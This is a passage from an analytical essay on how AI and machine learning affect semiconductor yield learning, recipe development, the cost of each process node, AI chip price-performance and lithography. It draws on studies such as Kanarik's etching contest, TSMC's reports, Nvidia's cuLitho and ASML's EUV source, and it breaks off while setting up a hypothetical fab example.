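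Steadier machines also reduce the number of wafers needed for experiments. Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, argued that random variation between wafers hides the effect of a change in recipe, so plants with less variation can learn more effectively. If yield varies from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a one-point improvement takes about 400 wafers with each recipe by the usual statistical standards. If the standard deviation is 2.5 points, it takes about 100. Process control can thus speed up learning even where it does little to raise yield directly.

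### Finding the cause of a defect

Inspection produces far more images than engineers can study, and machine learning suits the task of classifying the defects in them. Newer systems also try to explain the defects. *SemiFA* (2026) describes a set of AI agents that classify a defect image, look up recent alarms and sensor readings from the machine involved, and retrieve the five most similar past cases. A model that handles both images and text then ranks the likely causes. For example, it might connect a ring of defects with an alarm about drifting plasma power.

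Retrieving past cases could matter more than it seems. Appleyard and colleagues found that the documents handed over with a new process often left out failed experiments, which survived only in an engineer's notebook or memory. Companies had to move people between sites to pass this knowledge on.

The cause of a defect often lies many steps before the point where the defect appears, and it may be a combination of steps. *Cross-Process Defect Attribution using Potential Loss Analysis* (Idé and Miyaguchi, 2025) describes a method developed at IBM to find such causes. For each point in a wafer's route, the method estimates the lowest defect density the wafer could still reach if everything afterwards went as well as possible. Suppose this estimate is 0.10 defects per cm² up to a certain etching step and 0.16 after it. The method attributes the increase to that step, which has done damage that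 nothing later can undo. The paper demonstrates this on real wafer histories. Like any method that learns from past production, it needs wafers that took different routes, and engineers still have to confirm the result by changing the suspected step and running more wafers.

### Choosing the next experiment

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of AI in recipe development, a contest at the toolmaker Lam Research. Players had to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. A real experiment costs over a thousand dollars, so the contest ran on a simulator that Lam had calibrated with existing data. It charged players $1,000 per recipe plus $1,000 per batch of recipes. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

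Six process engineers with PhDs took part. The best, one of three with more than seven years of experience, reached the target for $105,000. The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a rough statistical model to the results so far and picks the next recipe where the model predicts improvement or its predictions are very uncertain. Three such algorithms started from 32 random recipes and made 100 attempts each. Only 13 of the 300 attempts cost less than the expert's. Kanarik and colleagues let one of the other attempts continue past the expert's budget, and it reached the target for $739,000.

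The algorithms did much better when the expert started the search and handed over partway. The best combination reached the target for a median of $52,000. Handing over too early left the algorithms with too little guidance, and handing over too late meant the expert had already spent money on fine-tuning that the algorithms did better. The expert also supplied data, but contributed mostly by narrowing the range of settings to search, which made a random recipe about 90 times as likely to succeed.

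Combining the expert with an algorithm would save much less time than money. The engineers tried about four recipes per batch, so at that size the expert's $105,000 would pay for about 21 rounds of experiments. The algorithms tried one recipe at a time. If the expert spent half of the $52,000 and an algorithm spent the rest, they would run about 18 rounds in total. That would halve the cost but cut the time by only about 14%. Algorithms that propose several recipes at once could save more time, but might cost more.

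Kanarik's algorithms had no built-in knowledge of plasma physics, a weakness that language models may not share. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, asked agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, both since superseded, to tune atomic layer deposition. This process builds a film by exposing the wafer to two gases in turn, each of which stops reacting once it has covered the surface. The agents had to find exposure times just long enough for that to happen, with no prior data on the process, and chose every experiment themselves. They reported success in nearly every run, after 5 to 26 experiments on average depending on the model, the process and the starting point.

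But when the agents started from exposures that were much too short on a slow process, the settings they chose gave on average 86% of full film growth for GPT-5 and 92% for o3. Their answers also varied a lot between identical runs. The task was far easier than the etching contest, because the agents had only two settings to choose and the simulated reactor consisted of a few equations. So the study shows that a language model can supply some of the knowledge that Kanarik's algorithms had to get from the expert, but not yet that it can replace the expert on a hard step.

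A model that predicts results from recipes can also be run in reverse to suggest recipes. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) does this with a model of the finished device and small sets of production data. But such a model is trained only on recipes that the factory already uses, and the best new recipe may lie outside their range.

### What TSMC says about its own fabs

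TSMC uses most of these methods. Its annual report for 2025 lists uses of machine learning in yield analysis, process control, fault detection, virtual metrology and defect inspection, and says generative AI now speeds up the detection of process variation and the analysis that follows. The report gives no figures for the effect on yield.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, TSMC said at its 2026 technology symposium that AI-assisted comparison of machine settings had cut the time needed to validate new tools and bring them to volume production by more than 20%. If that process takes six months, a 20% cut brings a new tool into production about five weeks earlier. TSMC also said that it uses generative AI to search for settings that push machines closer to their physical limits without harming the wafers, but gave no figure for the benefit. For comparison,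 it said that a reorganisation that brought research and factory staff closer together had made the transfer of 2 nm technology 20% faster than that of 3 nm.

TSMC also reports that yield learning has gone better on 2 nm, which entered mass production in late 2025, than on 3 nm (TechNode, *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges*, 2026). AI may have contributed, but other things also changed. TSMC planned to bring five 2 nm fabs into production in 2026, with 45% more first-year output than 3 nm had, and more fabs provide more wafers to learn from. When TSMC showed its chart in 2025, it named production volume and product variety as the main drivers of falling defect density. *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology* (Nenni, 2026) similarly attributes the improvement on large dies to experience across several generations, and mentions AI mainly as a way to get more output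 from existing fabs.

The measured results cover prediction error, fault tracing and the cost of experiments. The claims about whole fabs come from TSMC, which sells the chips those fabs make and has published no comparison of a ramp with and without AI. Such a comparison would be hard to make because TSMC introduces each node only once and has used machine learning for years. Some of the effect of machine learning is probably already in the recent learning curves, which look much like the older ones. That is evidence against a large effect so far, though perhaps only weak evidence, because each node is also harder than the last.

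### Do wafers or ideas set the pace?

People who work in fabs often object that better analysis can't make wafers move through the factory faster. One engineer who builds AI systems for a chip factory argued in an online post that even AI that could do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth rate of chip output by only 20–30% over the next few years. A full run through an advanced process takes months, and leading fabs have needed one to two years of such runs to get a new process working well. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. Some failures appear only when a fab runs a thousand wafers a day, and some don't show up in sensor data. On this view, simulation can't replace the runs because it can't include interactions that haven't been discovered yet.

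A fab can get by with fewer runs if it chooses them better. Suppose that a new process needs six cycles, each with 16 weeks of waiting for wafers and 4 weeks of analysis and planning, for a total of 120 weeks. AI that made the analysis and planning instant would save 24 weeks, or 20%. If it also reduced the number of cycles from six to four, the total would be 64 weeks, just over half the original time. Reducing the number of cycles would therefore save more time than speeding up the analysis, but there is less evidence that AI can do it.

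In practice, fabs start new batches before earlier ones finish, and engineers developing a single module can process a wafer through only the steps they are studying, which takes days instead of months. Tools like Kanarik's could save the most time on this work. Joining the modules is harder to speed up, because problems between two distant steps show up only on wafers that have been through both. Running several fabs in parallel gives engineers more data per month, but it doesn't produce the first finished wafer any sooner.

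The experiments described above can't settle this. The most encouraging ones, those of Kanarik and Yanguas-Gil, used simulators in place of the factory, so they could not reveal any effect the simulators leave out. Real processes also drift, and real measurements contain errors.

There is some evidence that an imperfect simulation can still save wafers. *Analytics-statistics mixed training and its fitness to semisupervised manufacturing* (2019) describes an etching model trained on both measured data and a simple physics simulation. It predicted results considerably better than an ordinary neural network trained without the simulation, especially where measurements were scarce. In the chemical industry, Appleyard and colleagues noted, American companies relied heavily on pilot plants until about 1960, and computer simulation later appeared to make these plants less important. In semiconductors,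 however, small-scale development fabs had become more important by 1996 as processes grew more complex. AI would have to reverse that trend, and simulating a whole modern process would probably take much better physical models as well as faster analysis.

Most likely, AI can shorten the analysis and reduce the number of experiments on individual steps, but a fab will still need several full runs for each new process. A good test would be whether chipmakers need fewer full runs between the first test chip and mass production at each new node, but they don't publish those numbers.

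### A level shift that repeats at each node

Suppose AI doubled the speed of yield learning at a node where the defect density would otherwise fall steadily from 0.2 to 0.05 per cm² over two years and then stay there. In the simple model, an average of 44% of 8 cm² dies would work over those two years without the speedup. With learning twice as fast, the fab reaches 0.05 after one year and the average rises to 56%, so the same wafers produce 25% more working chips. After the two years, the yield is 67% with or without the speedup. If the fab makes the same number of wafers each year for five years, it produces 8% more working chips in total. AI chips' performance per dollar has been improving by about that much every three months.

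Within a single node, faster learning would be a break in the strict sense for a while. Across nodes, it would be a level shift, because each node starts again with a high defect density, so every new node would get the same benefit but the benefits would not multiply. Even raising yield from 67% to 100% at every node would equal only about a year and a half of progress.

Faster yield learning could change the slope only if it brought new nodes forward, so that each generation's gains in density and efficiency came more often. TSMC's A14 test chips are well ahead of where its 2 nm test chips were at the same stage, but the company still plans to start mass production of A14 in 2028. The cost of each new generation also affects whether chipmakers would use faster learning to move to new nodes sooner.

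## The cost of each new process generation

A chipmaker that learns a process faster can move to the next node sooner, but it will do so only if the next node pays. For decades new nodes paid almost automatically because they made transistors cheaper. Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore’s Law*, writes the cost of a transistor as a product:

**cost per transistor = processing cost per mm² of working silicon × area per transistor**

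Dividing the cost of a wafer by the number of working transistors on it gives the same answer. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². If it costs $20,000 and each square millimetre holds 292 million transistors, a billion transistors cost $0.97. If only 70% of the dies work, a billion working transistors cost $1.39.

A new node shrinks each transistor but raises the cost of the wafer, which needs more steps and more expensive machines. If the wafer costs 50% more, density also has to rise by 50% to keep the cost per transistor the same.

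### Wafer prices and fab costs

TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, so the available figures come from analysts and the trade press. The website Live in the Future combined these estimates with published transistor densities. Its calculation leaves out yield, so the costs in the last column are lower than any real chip's.

| Node | Production start at TSMC | Wafer price | Transistors per mm² | Cost per billion transistors |
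|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | $2,000 | 2.5 million | $11.30 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | $3,000 | 15 million | $2.77 |
| 16 nm | 2014 | $4,600 | 29 million | $2.25 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $10,000 | 91 million | $1.55 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,000 | 171 million | $1.32 |
| 3 nm | 2022 | $20,000 | 292 million | $0.97 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | $30,000 | 359 million | $1.18 |

On these figures, cost per transistor fell about 18% a year between 90 nm and 28 nm, and about 9% a year from 28 nm to 3 nm. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip component data also uses $20,000 for 3 nm, with a range of $17,000 to $22,000, but a slightly higher figure for 5 nm, $17,500.

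Whether a 2 nm transistor costs more than a 3 nm one depends on a disputed wafer price. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* repeats a newspaper report of a price above $30,000 per wafer. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites a report that implies a price of $22,000 to $24,000. A 2 nm transistor costs 22% more than a 3 nm one at $30,000 per wafer, but 2–10% less at the lower prices.

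Fabs have also become much more expensive. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, puts the capital needed for 50,000 wafers a month at about $16 billion for 5 nm and $28–30 billion for 2 nm and its successor A16. Spread over five years of full production, that is about $5,300 per wafer at 5 nm and $9,300–10,000 at 2 nm and A16. At earlier transitions, companies could reuse much of their old equipment, 60–70% at the last major one by Bajarin's estimate. Far less carries over now, because nanosheet transistors and, at A16, power wiring on the back of the wafer need different machines.

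In Bajarin's model, a large AI die costs about $5.40 per billion transistors at 5 nm and about $11 at A16. The 5 nm figure is four times the one in the table, but yield and layout can explain most of the gap. Real designs don't reach the published density, partly because they need room for wiring. At 60% of that density and a 45% yield, the table's $1.32 would become $4.90. Bajarin pieced together the A16 estimate from incomplete data, gives a range from the high single digits to the low teens, and is more confident that the cost per transistor is rising than in the exact figure. Some of the increase could also fade as yields on the new node improve.

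### The faster cycle of the 1990s

From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, a new node arrived about every three years. Each one shrank the smallest feature by 30%, which halved the area of a transistor. Wafer processing became more expensive at each node, but chipmakers occasionally switched to larger wafers, which sharply cut the cost per square millimetre. Over long periods, these effects nearly cancelled out, so the cost of a transistor halved about every three years, a fall of about 21% a year.

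In the mid-1990s, new nodes began to arrive every two years instead of every three, so the cost per transistor was expected to fall faster, by 29% a year. Over a decade, transistors would become about 10 times cheaper with a three-year cycle and 32 times cheaper with a two-year cycle.

Flamm traces the change to SEMATECH, a US research consortium for which he later worked as a consultant. In the early 1990s it sponsored a roadmap meant to speed up new manufacturing technology and make American chipmakers more competitive. A node needs new lithography, materials, equipment and design software at the same time, and a delay in any of them delays the node. The roadmap gave all the suppliers a common schedule, and it became international as the supply chain spread across the world. Intel also wanted to catch up with the leading memory makers, which were three years ahead of it in 1991. It did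 so by 1997 by adopting a new node every two years while the rest of the industry still took three.

Economists disagreed at first about when the cycle for new process generations shortened from three years to two. Industry roadmaps dated the shift to 1995, and later editions moved it to 1998. Flamm sides with Ana Aizcorbe, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, who argued for a date closer to the middle of the decade. Dale Jorgenson made the shift a central part of his 2001 explanation for the revival of US productivity growth.

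Prices also fell faster, although the drop overstates the change in technology. DRAM prices fell 17% a year from 1990 to 1995 and 46% a year from 1995 to 1999, but they had also fallen about 45% a year between 1974 and 1985. Flamm attributes the slow decade in between largely to trade disputes, so part of the acceleration was a return to the earlier rate. Profit margins also shrank in the late 1990s and recovered after 2001. Microprocessor buyers got faster chips as well as cheaper transistors. Intel's desktop processors improved about 60% a year on standard performance tests between 1995 and 2000.

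The episode is still the best historical evidence that organised research can steepen the learning curve. If cumulative transistor output had kept growing at 79% a year, the long-run average in Lafond and colleagues' data, the shorter cycle would have raised the fitted learning rate from 24% to 34%. The steeper slope lasted for more than a decade.

The roadmap changed how often nodes arrived but left the gain from each about the same. It worked by getting many suppliers to finish at the same time, so AI that sped up only one of them would probably not have shortened the cycle, though AI that helped all of them might have. The industry also had plenty of room left to shrink transistors in the 1990s, and Nicholas Bloom and co-authors later documented that keeping up the pace took ever more researchers.

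### The flattening after 2012

The two-year cycle ended with Intel's 14 nm node in 2014. Its 10 nm node took about five more years. By then the levelling-off in transistor costs that Stanford University describes had already begun, and other evidence points to the nodes just after 28 nm:

- At a technical conference in 2023, Google's Milind Shah showed that the cost per transistor had stalled at 28 nm and stayed flat from one generation to the next, according to Or-Bach, the head of a company that develops 3D chips and an early forecaster of the stall. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes the same analysis as showing an increase.
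- The chip designer Marvell gave investors similar figures in 2020. As *Cost of transistors* explains, wafer prices began to rise faster than density from the 20 nm generation on.
- Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm node altogether and kept making graphics chips at 28 nm for five years, as Flamm recounts.
- Memory prices, which had fallen 27–38% a year between 2005 and 2011 on five Korean and Japanese indexes, then changed by between +2% and −14% a year until 2016.

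One cause was that wafers stopped getting larger. Intel had expected to adopt 450 mm wafers at 22 nm, but the industry never did. Intel's processing cost per square millimetre rose about 2.5-fold between 130 nm and 14 nm, with no move to larger wafers to bring it back down.

The charts of rising transistor costs are less independent than they look. Cadence, which makes chip design software, reported a talk in which Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM traced all such charts at the time to a single model-based report by the consultancy IBS. Live in the Future's table also draws on IBS estimates. But the decisions of Nvidia and AMD do not depend on anyone's model, and both companies had a strong incentive to use cheaper transistors if they could get them.

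Intel was the main dissenter. It told investors in 2015 that its cost per transistor was still falling, and falling faster than before. Flamm compared that presentation with one from 2012, which showed falls of about 30% a year in the early 2000s, slowing to about 18% after 45 nm. The 2015 version showed falls of only 12–18% a year in the early 2000s, then 19% a year to 14 nm. Flamm thinks Intel had probably switched from the density of real chips to a theoretical density, which ignores the extra space that wiring takes up. Intel also forecast a 21% annual fall on the way to 10 nm, but the node came two years late, so even the forecast cost would have meant a fall of under 10% a year.

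Intel's production volume may explain part of the disagreement. A fab needs a set of masks for each design, and a set cost $10–18 million at 14 nm, compared with $450,000–700,000 at 130 nm. A 14 nm set adds $2,000–3,600 to the cost of each wafer for a chip that uses 5,000 wafers, but only $100–180 for one that uses 100,000. Intel made hundreds of millions of processors a year from a few designs, so its costs could keep falling while those of companies that made fewer chips stalled. Leading AI chips also sell in large numbers, so mask costs matter less for them than for most chips.

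#### A dispute over quality-adjusted prices

If chips get better, their prices alone don't show how much cheaper computing has become. The official US price index showed microprocessor prices falling 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2015) estimates that they fell 43% a year over the same period.

The official price index follows the price of each chip model over time. During the 2000s, Intel increasingly left a model's list price unchanged after launch. If it then sold a faster model at the same price, buyers got more for their money, but the index recorded no change. Byrne and colleagues (2017) argue that this biased the index. They used a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on a product's characteristics and then tracks the price of a fixed level of quality. They measured quality by scores on standard performance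 tests and used prices only from each model's first year on sale.

Flamm objects that a test score leaves out features that affect production cost. In a simulated market where the price actually fell by $10, a regression that included only speed and time estimated a fall of $75. He also cites Sawyer and So, who reproduced the fast decline and then found a much slower one after adding other chip characteristics. Flamm's own index for Intel's desktop processors, built from a longer list of characteristics, fell only 3.5% a year between 2010 and 2014.

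Byrne and colleagues suspected that large buyers were receiving growing discounts off the list price. Flamm tested this by comparing retail and list prices up to 2010, and found no change in the relationship between them. That counts against the suspicion, but the discounts remain secret. Flamm's evidence seems stronger overall, since Sawyer and So showed that the fast decline depends on leaving out information about the chips.

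Neither side's index measures the cost of a transistor. A processor can give buyers more for their money because its designers use the transistors better, and AI chips have improved this way on a much larger scale.

### Why AI chips kept getting better value

Epoch AI measures the price-performance of AI chips by dividing the combined peak performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. This measure has grown about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation (uncertainty range 36–66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave 49% as the current rate in November. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in volume in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful. Its price-performance is therefore 37 times as high, which also works out at about 49% a year.

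The recent rate is faster than the longer-run doubling every 2.5 years, but it is based on only 12 quarters of data. Price-performance grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Because the fit includes that single jump, it is an unreliable basis for a long-term forecast.

The figures also depend on who makes the chip. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the GB300's performance per dollar, but Epoch AI bases the TPU's cost on what Google pays its suppliers, while the price of a GB300 includes Nvidia's profit. A shift in spending towards companies' own chips would therefore raise measured price-performance even if the technology did not improve.

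Most of the technical gains came from design. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, compares the company's chips from 2012 to 2024. Peak speed for running AI models rose about 5,000-fold, and Dally divides the gain as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16–32 |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic each | 12.5 |
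| Newer process nodes, 28 nm to 4 nm | 2.5–3 |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 |
| More silicon per chip | 2 |

The upper figures multiply to 4,800, or about 12.2 doublings, of which newer nodes contributed 1.6. In NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Dally attributed only a 2.5-fold gain to the move from 28 nm to 5 nm.

The second row shows how design can get more out of the same transistors. In Dally's example, based on an old 45 nm process, a chip uses about 30 picojoules to fetch an instruction and its data, but only 1.5 picojoules for a single multiply-and-add. An instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic and the same 30 for fetching. Most of the energy then goes into arithmetic, so the chip can do far more computing within the same power limit.

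These factors describe speed per chip, and they don't all improve price-performance. Doubling the silicon in a package roughly doubles the silicon cost, although two dies in one package exchange data faster than two separate chips can. Epoch AI's 49% figure excludes gains from shorter number formats because it multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore scores the same. As the easy gains from shorter formats run out, progress in useful computing will slow, but the slowdown won't show up directly in this measure.

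Nvidia's Bill Dally expects another 10-fold efficiency gain from better number formats, skipping more zeros and moving less data. He has a stake in this forecast because Nvidia sells the chips. But these are all design problems, so an AI system can work on them without waiting for a new fab.

New nodes still matter to AI companies even when transistors don't get cheaper, because they let designers fit more computing into a die with limited size and power. Bajarin finds that large buyers now judge chips by throughput per watt and revenue per data centre, and will pay more per transistor if the whole system earns more. Demand for AI chips has therefore made it worthwhile to build nodes that might not have been profitable before.

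### What an AI chip costs to make

Transistors are also a small part of what an AI chip costs. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the components in chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon:

| Component | Share, early 2024 | Share, late 2025 | Widest range, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 52% | 63% | 54–73% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% | 9–19% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% | 9–22% |
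| Other parts | 15% | 10% | 7–12% |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that total spending on these components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, with memory accounting for about $20 billion of the increase. The estimates exclude servers, networking, cooling and buildings.

Suppose AI tools halved the cost of logic dies through better yield and cheaper wafer processing, and changed nothing else. If logic makes up 13% of component costs, the components would cost 6.5% less. A chipmaker could then produce 7% more computing power for the same component budget, equal to about two months of progress at 49% a year. Even if logic makes up 19%, the top of the range, the saving would be 9.5%. Halving the cost of memory would save 31.5%, equal to more than 11 months of progress.

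The effect on buyers might be even smaller, because production costs make up only about a quarter of what Nvidia charges. If Nvidia passed on the full saving, the price would fall by about 1.6%. Similarly, if more expensive wafers raised the cost of logic dies by 50%, the component cost would rise by only 6.5%.

Better yield is worth more than this while logic wafers are the tightest constraint, because each extra working die then becomes another chip.

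Research that makes the logic die faster lowers the cost per unit of computing much more than research that makes the die cheaper. If a die did twice as much computing at the same cost and the rest of the package didn't have to change, the component cost per unit of computing would halve. But a faster processor usually needs more memory to keep it supplied with data. If the memory cost doubled along with the speed and other costs stayed the same, the component cost per unit of computing would fall by only about 18%.

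## Lithography: computing the masks and exposing the wafers

Lithography prints circuit patterns onto wafers. Software computes the masks before production starts, and machines then use those masks to expose one wafer after another. Graphics processors (GPUs) and neural networks have made mask computation dozens of times faster. But the exposure machines determine how many wafers a fab can print, and they have improved much more slowly, mainly through advances in physics and mechanics.

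### Why a mask is not a copy of the pattern

Light spreads out when it meets features about as small as its own wavelength. This effect, diffraction, sends the light from the finest details off at the widest angles, and a machine's optics collect light only up to a certain angle. The optics miss the rest, so the image loses its sharp edges. On the wafer, corners come out rounded, line ends come out short, and neighbouring lines change each other's width. The finest lines a machine can print follow the formula

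**half-pitch = k₁ · λ / NA**

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and λ is the wavelength, 13.5 nm for EUV light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures the widest angle at which the optics collect light, and is 0.33 in standard EUV machines. A lower k₁ means the pattern is harder to print, and k₁ cannot fall below 0.25 with a single exposure. Lines that repeat every 28 nm have a half-pitch of 14 nm, which gives a k₁ of 0.34. This close to the limit, a mask that simply copied the design would print badly.

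Chipmakers therefore distort the mask so that the blurred image comes out right. In the standard method, optical proximity correction (OPC), software cuts the outline of every shape into short segments and repeats a loop:

1. It simulates the pattern that the current mask would print.
2. It measures how far each printed edge lies from its intended position.
3. It calculates how far to move each segment. If a printed edge is 3 nm off and moves 1.5 nm for every nanometre of change in the mask, the segment has to move 2 nm.
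4. It checks the moves against the rules of mask making, such as minimum widths and gaps, and rejects any that break them.

Inverse lithography technology (ILT) starts from the pattern the chipmaker wants on the wafer and searches for the mask that would print it most reliably. The mask is often a set of curves that looks little like the circuit. Such masks print better, but ILT typically takes about ten times as much computing as OPC.

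Simulation accounts for much of the work in both methods. Its core is the equation

**I = Σ wₖ · |O ⊗ Φₖ|²**

I is the brightness at each point on the wafer, O is the light leaving the mask, each Φₖ is a blur pattern set by the machine's optics, and wₖ is its weight. The symbol ⊗ means that the software slides the blur pattern across the whole mask and adds up the contributions at every point. The brightness at each point therefore depends on the surrounding part of the mask, and the software has to repeat the calculation in every round of the loop for every layer.

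*Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on designs with 1.6 billion shapes in 22 mm². At that density, one layer of an 800 mm² AI die would hold about 58 billion. EUV adds to the computation because the mask's pattern is thick enough to cast shadows. Nvidia estimates that mask computation uses tens of billions of processor hours a year, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA's 'cuLitho' Computational Lithography Adopted By TSMC and Synopsys For Production Use*.

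### What GPUs and neural networks changed

Nvidia's cuLitho is a set of programs that run mask computation on GPUs instead of ordinary processors (CPUs). Moving only the simulation to GPUs would have achieved little, because of a rule called Amdahl's law:

**speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)**

Here p is the share of the original running time that a programmer accelerates and s is the factor by which that part gets faster. Simulation often takes about half the running time of OPC, so even infinitely fast simulation would only double the overall speed. A 50-fold speed-up requires accelerating at least 98% of the original running time. Nvidia therefore rewrote the geometry code for GPUs too, although it suits them less well than simulation does. Its programs for combining overlapping shapes run 34 times as fast as CPU versions, and those for finding neighbouring shapes run 165 times as fast.

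Mukhopadhyay and colleagues at Nvidia and the Belgian research centre IMEC tested the complete system on 25 layouts for a 3 nm process. GPUs alone made it 34 times as fast as the CPU version, or about five doublings. The team then added a neural network that predicts how far each segment will have moved after 16 rounds of ordinary OPC. The normal loop starts from that prediction and needs only half as many rounds. This made the system another 1.7 times as fast, less than one doubling, and 57 times as fast as the CPU version overall.

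The physics simulation still corrects and checks every mask, so a poor prediction should slow the process more than it reduces accuracy. Many earlier networks produced the finished mask directly. They worked acceptably on small samples but not on full chips, and their masks often broke the manufacturing rules.

Costs fell much less than running time. For a fab that processes 30 layers a day, the GPU system would cut the computing cost per layer 5.7-fold and reduce power use from 37.6 to 2.9 megawatts. Nvidia, which sells the GPUs, chose to compare them with a CPU model from 2021. A newer CPU would probably have narrowed the gap.

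Part of the benefit may come from using the extra computing power to make better masks. The team corrected for three focus settings instead of one, which lowered the speed-up from 57 to 24. When IMEC printed wafers with the new masks, the range of focus over which patterns printed correctly widened from 59 to 80 nm, and the average error in line width across focus settings fell from 3.7 to 3.0 nm. No machine holds focus perfectly, so a wider range should mean fewer defects, although the study did not measure yield. The CPU masks had no correction for focus errors because it would have taken too much computation. The improvement therefore came from the extra correction that GPUs made practical, and the neural network contributed only speed.

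cuLitho is already in commercial use. TSMC and the design-software company Synopsys adopted it in 2024, and TSMC reported speed-ups of 45-fold for curved masks and almost 60-fold for masks with straight edges. In October 2024, NVIDIA described TSMC as moving the system into production. Nvidia put the extra gain from AI at a factor of two that year, slightly above the 1.7 in the 2026 test. ASML also uses AI to make its own OPC software faster and more accurate. Researchers are still trying to get more from the neural networks, for example with reinforcement learning in *Pushing the Limits of Inverse Lithography with Generative Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

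### What sets the number of wafers per hour

Nearly all materials absorb EUV light, so the exposure machine works in a near vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. To produce the light, the machine fires lasers at droplets of molten tin, 60,000 of them a second in the latest commercial models. One pulse flattens the droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma that emits EUV light. The time each wafer takes is

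**seconds per wafer = (dose × wafer area) / power reaching the wafer + overhead**

Dose is the energy per square centimetre that the resist, the light-sensitive coating, needs to register the pattern. At a dose of 30 millijoules per cm², a wafer of about 707 cm² needs about 21 joules. ASML's current machines have a 600-watt source and handle about 220 wafers an hour, or one every 16.4 seconds. The source can emit about 9,800 joules in that time, so only about 0.2% of its light has to reach the resist. The mirrors and the mask absorb much of the rest, so better optics, like a stronger source, can raise output.

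A more sensitive resist would also shorten the exposure, but it makes printing less reliable. EUV photons carry so much energy that a dose of 30 millijoules per cm² delivers only about 20 of them per square nanometre. A spot 10 nm on each side receives about 2,000, and the number varies randomly by about 2.2%. With half the dose, the variation rises to 3.2%. The resist absorbs only some of the photons, so the variation in absorbed photons is larger. A chip has billions of such spots, and a few extreme cases are enough to ruin it.

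Overhead includes loading and aligning the wafer and moving the stage that carries it. A machine prints about 100 fields on each wafer, and the stage changes direction between them. As exposures get shorter, these movements take up a larger share of the time spent on each wafer.

A fab's output also depends on uptime, the share of time that a machine is available, and on the number of times each wafer has to pass through:

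**finished wafers per hour = machines × wafers per hour × uptime / EUV exposures per wafer**

If a wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, one machine rated at 220 wafers an hour with 90% uptime can finish about 10 wafers an hour. Real output seems to be much lower. SemiAnalysis' *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* estimates that an EUV machine costing $225 million can produce more than $650 million of finished wafers a year. At $20,000 per wafer, that is 32,500 wafers a year, or fewer than four an hour. The assumed price and number of exposures may explain some of the gap, but fabs also use higher doses than the one used for the rating, and machines sometimes wait for wafers.

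AI could probably recover some of this lost output sooner than it could raise the rated speed. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes using AI to predict failures, diagnose faults, and predict how the mask will heat up so that the machine can compensate for the distortion. It adds that repairs of new and complex systems such as EUV machines still depend heavily on human experts. It doesn't report how many extra wafers have resulted from using AI.

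### The 1,000-watt source

ASML first demonstrated a 1,000-watt EUV light source in April 2025, and said in February 2026 that the source could run at that power under the conditions customers would require. The company expects its machines to process about 330 wafers an hour by 2030, up from 220, according to a Reuters report in CGTN's *ASML unveils EUV light source advance that could yield 50% more chips* (2026). ASML sees a reasonably clear path to 1,500 watts and no fundamental obstacle to 2,000.

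The gain came from a higher droplet rate of about 100,000 a second, a stronger laser and a second pulse to shape each droplet. Neither ASML nor Reuters credits AI with any part of the 1,000-watt result. ASML does say that neural networks could cut one simulation of gas flow in a source component from 24 hours to seconds, so engineers could compare many more designs. That might speed up the next improvements, but ASML presents it as a potential use.

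Source power alone probably won't produce the full 50% gain. Going from 600 to 1,000 watts cuts exposure time by 40%. For that alone to bring the total time per wafer from 16.4 to 10.9 seconds, exposure would have to take 13.6 seconds today, leaving only 2.7 seconds for loading, aligning and about 100 changes of direction. ASML is therefore probably also counting on faster stages or better optics. A conference abstract by ASML's Greet Storms, published by the industry association SEMI, includes both in ASML's plans, along with higher source power. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, expects throughput to eventually reach 400–500 wafers an hour, with source power no longer the limit.

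The target of 330 wafers an hour by 2030 largely continues an existing trend. ASML's machines went from 125 wafers an hour in 2018 to 220 by 2026, a rise of about 7% a year. Reaching the target would take about 11% a year, but the 2018 rating assumed a lower dose, so earlier progress was faster than these figures suggest. A 50% gain over four years is also small next to the growth in AI computing power, which at the recent rate of about 2.5-fold a year increases by 50% in about five months.

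### A faster mask and a faster machine

A hypothetical fab runs 20 EUV machines around the clock, each averaging 100 exposures an hour. Every wafer needs 20 exposures, so the fab finishes 100 wafers an hour, or 72,000 in a 30-day month. Computing the masks for a new chip takes 30 days.

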